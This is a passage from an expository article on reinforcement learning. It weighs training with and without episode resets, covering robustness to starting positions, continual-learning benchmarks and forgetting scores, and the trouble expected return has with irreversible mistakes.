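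The one clear advantage of learning without resets was that agents depended less on their starting position. When the mug task started from random positions, the score of the agent trained with frequent resets dropped by 37.4%, while the scores of two agents trained with rare resets dropped by only 2% and 14.3%, apparently because these two had already practised from many awkward positions. These results come from five runs per method with algorithms available in 2021, so they show that removing resets lowers performance but not how well current methods would perform without them.

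### The case for keeping episodes

The studies that criticise episodes also give reasons to keep them. Sharma and colleagues note that an episode naturally captures what it means to complete a task. When they scored agents by average reward during training, with no separate test, ordinary learning did best on two of the six tasks. An agent that reaches the goal can stay there and collect reward without practising, so a high score does not mean it could do the task again from the start.

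Even researchers who study continual learning use episodes. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks that divide the agent's experience into a series of tasks with fixed rules and measure its return or success rate on each. If an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts just after learning a task and in 60% after learning all the later ones, its forgetting score is 0.3. These benchmarks represent a changing world as a series of stationary ones, which makes different methods comparable.

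This approximation works when the world changes slowly compared with the time the agent needs to learn, because the learned policy then stays useful for a while. The cooling plants' networks could go a day between updates, and a policy trained on one Atari robot was a useful starting point for a second robot.

It works less well when a mistake is permanent, because the agent doesn't get the many fresh starts that the average is taken over. Bowling and Elelimy similarly consider expected return weak when an agent cannot get back to earlier states. Their own measure does not solve this problem, since it doesn't count the fall against an agent that is already in the pit. A designer who cares about such mistakes has to prevent them another way, for example by training in a simulator where the agent can fall into the pit and start again.
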